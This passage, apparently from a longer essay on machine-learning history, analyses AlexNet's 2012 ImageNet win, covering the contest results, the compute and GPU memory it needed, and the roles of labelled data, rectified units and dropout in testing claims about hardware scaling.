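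The same method gives a forecast for the 2012 ImageNet contest. Even if a lack of computing power had held neural networks back, a win was far from certain, because somebody had to enter a large network and get it to work. If the probability of a win was 0.6 in that case and 0.05 if the networks themselves were limited, the observer who put 55% on the computing-power explanation should have given a neural network about a 35% chance of winning.

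### The 2012 contest

Six teams entered the classification contest in 2012, and only one used a deep network. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto, describes that network, later known as AlexNet. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. It trained directly on colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 photograph. Training took about 90 epochs, or five to six days on two GTX 580 cards.

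The table combines the official results from ImageNet (2012) with Krizhevsky and colleagues' figure for a single network, which they measured on the validation images.

| System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Toronto, seven networks, two of them also trained on a larger ImageNet collection | 15.3% |
| Toronto, five networks, contest images only | 16.4% |
| Toronto, one network | 18.2% |
| University of Tokyo, Fisher vectors from several kinds of feature | 26.2% |
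| Oxford, Fisher vectors and SVMs | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA, about 1 million numbers per image | 27.1% |
| University of Amsterdam, improved colour features and SVMs | 29.6% |
| Xerox and INRIA, about 64,000 numbers per image | 33.4% |

The winning entry made 42% fewer errors than the runner-up. Of the 10.9-point gap, a single network accounts for 8.0 points, averaging five networks adds 1.8, and including two networks trained on extra images adds the last 1.1. Unlike the MNIST record, this gap cannot be due to chance, because each percentage point represents about 1,000 test images. Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a slightly deeper network on a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories. Its top-5 error was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published result.

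In the worked update, the win multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.05 = 12 and raises the observer's probability from 55% to 94%. The organisers later called 2012 "a turning point for large-scale object recognition", and by 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks.

The Xerox and INRIA entries show that the older approach also gained from extra computation. The larger system described each image with about sixteen times as many numbers and had an error rate 6.3 percentage points lower, although it also combined its features differently. Storing a million four-byte numbers for each of 1.2 million images would take 4.8 terabytes, so the team had to compress them. The scaling claim therefore held for both approaches. The network stood out for its low error, while the best entries from three other teams all finished between 26% and 27.1%.

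### What the network needed from its hardware

In their slides for the contest workshop, Krizhevsky and colleagues give the network 630 million connections. At six operations per connection per image, the same count used for the earlier networks, training took

630 million × 6 × 1.2 million images × 90 epochs ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is about 35 to 70 times the arithmetic the 2010 digit network needed. It implies that each card performed about 430 billion operations a second, which is plausible for a GTX 580.

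Very well-tuned code on a four-core CPU of the time would have taken about seven weeks to train the network, and four cores at the speed the Toronto speech group measured would have taken over four months. Training times that long were feasible for one network, but not for a project that trained seven and tested many variations. On older machines, most groups could not have completed even one run. At the speeds used earlier for the digit network, a 2004 PC would have needed about five years, a 1998 PC more than 40, and the Cray supercomputer of 1991 about six.

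Memory was a separate limit. The network took up about two gigabytes on each card, while the GTX 280 used to set the digit record in 2010 had one gigabyte. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the network's size was "limited mainly by the amount of memory available on current GPUs" and by how long they were willing to train. They thought their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

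One of their experiments tests the scaling claim fairly directly by comparing the two-card network with a smaller one that fitted on one card. The smaller network had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, and its top-5 error was 1.2 points higher. That difference probably understates the effect of halving the whole network, because the fully connected layers kept their full size. But the smaller network would still have beaten the runner-up by almost seven points, so winning did not depend on having the largest network that two cards could hold.

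Krizhevsky and colleagues' prediction that results would improve simply with faster GPUs and bigger datasets is hard to judge. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning error rates of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. But the contest's training set stayed at about 1.2 million images, and each of those winners had a new design, so the improvement didn't come from a bigger dataset or from faster GPUs alone.

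### What else was new in 2012

The labelled images were as important as the graphics cards. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that it had only recently become possible to collect millions of labelled images, and that convolutional networks had required too much computation to apply to high-resolution images on a large scale. Even with two GTX 580s, the network would have memorised a training set of only a few dozen images per category, and a 1998 PC could not have trained it on ImageNet.

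The two shortages ended at different times, though. Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 2010 version of the contest, where a single network had an error of 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the original winner. The training images had been available for two years, so a lack of labels cannot explain why nobody had done this in 2010. Slower cards with less memory may be part of the reason, but the programming and several of the training methods were also missing.

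In a test on CIFAR-10, a network with rectified units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with tanh units. If the same ratio held on ImageNet, training with tanh units would have taken about a month. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units. At the rate of progress that Cireşan and colleagues had estimated in 2010, hardware would have taken about two and a half to four years to become six times faster.

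Dropout, which switches off random units during training, roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted substantially. Krizhevsky and colleagues used it in two of the fully connected layers, which hold most of the weights. Training on random crops and mirror images of the photographs also reduced overfitting, and without them the team would have had to use much smaller networks. A CPU prepared the altered images while the GPUs trained on the previous batch, so they added no training time.

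Smaller changes also lowered the top-5 error. Scaling each unit's output according to the activity of neighbouring filters lowered it by 1.2 points, as much as doubling the number of filters did, and letting the pooling squares overlap lowered it by 0.3 points.

ImageNet therefore supports the scaling claim, and it supports the bottleneck claim for large photographs if labelled images count as a second bottleneck. It does not support the sufficiency claim. Nobody removed every ingredient introduced after the early 1990s and retrained the network, so their combined effect on the error rate was not measured. But Krizhevsky and colleagues needed rectified units to make training fast enough and dropout to control overfitting, even with 1.2 million images and two of the fastest graphics cards available.
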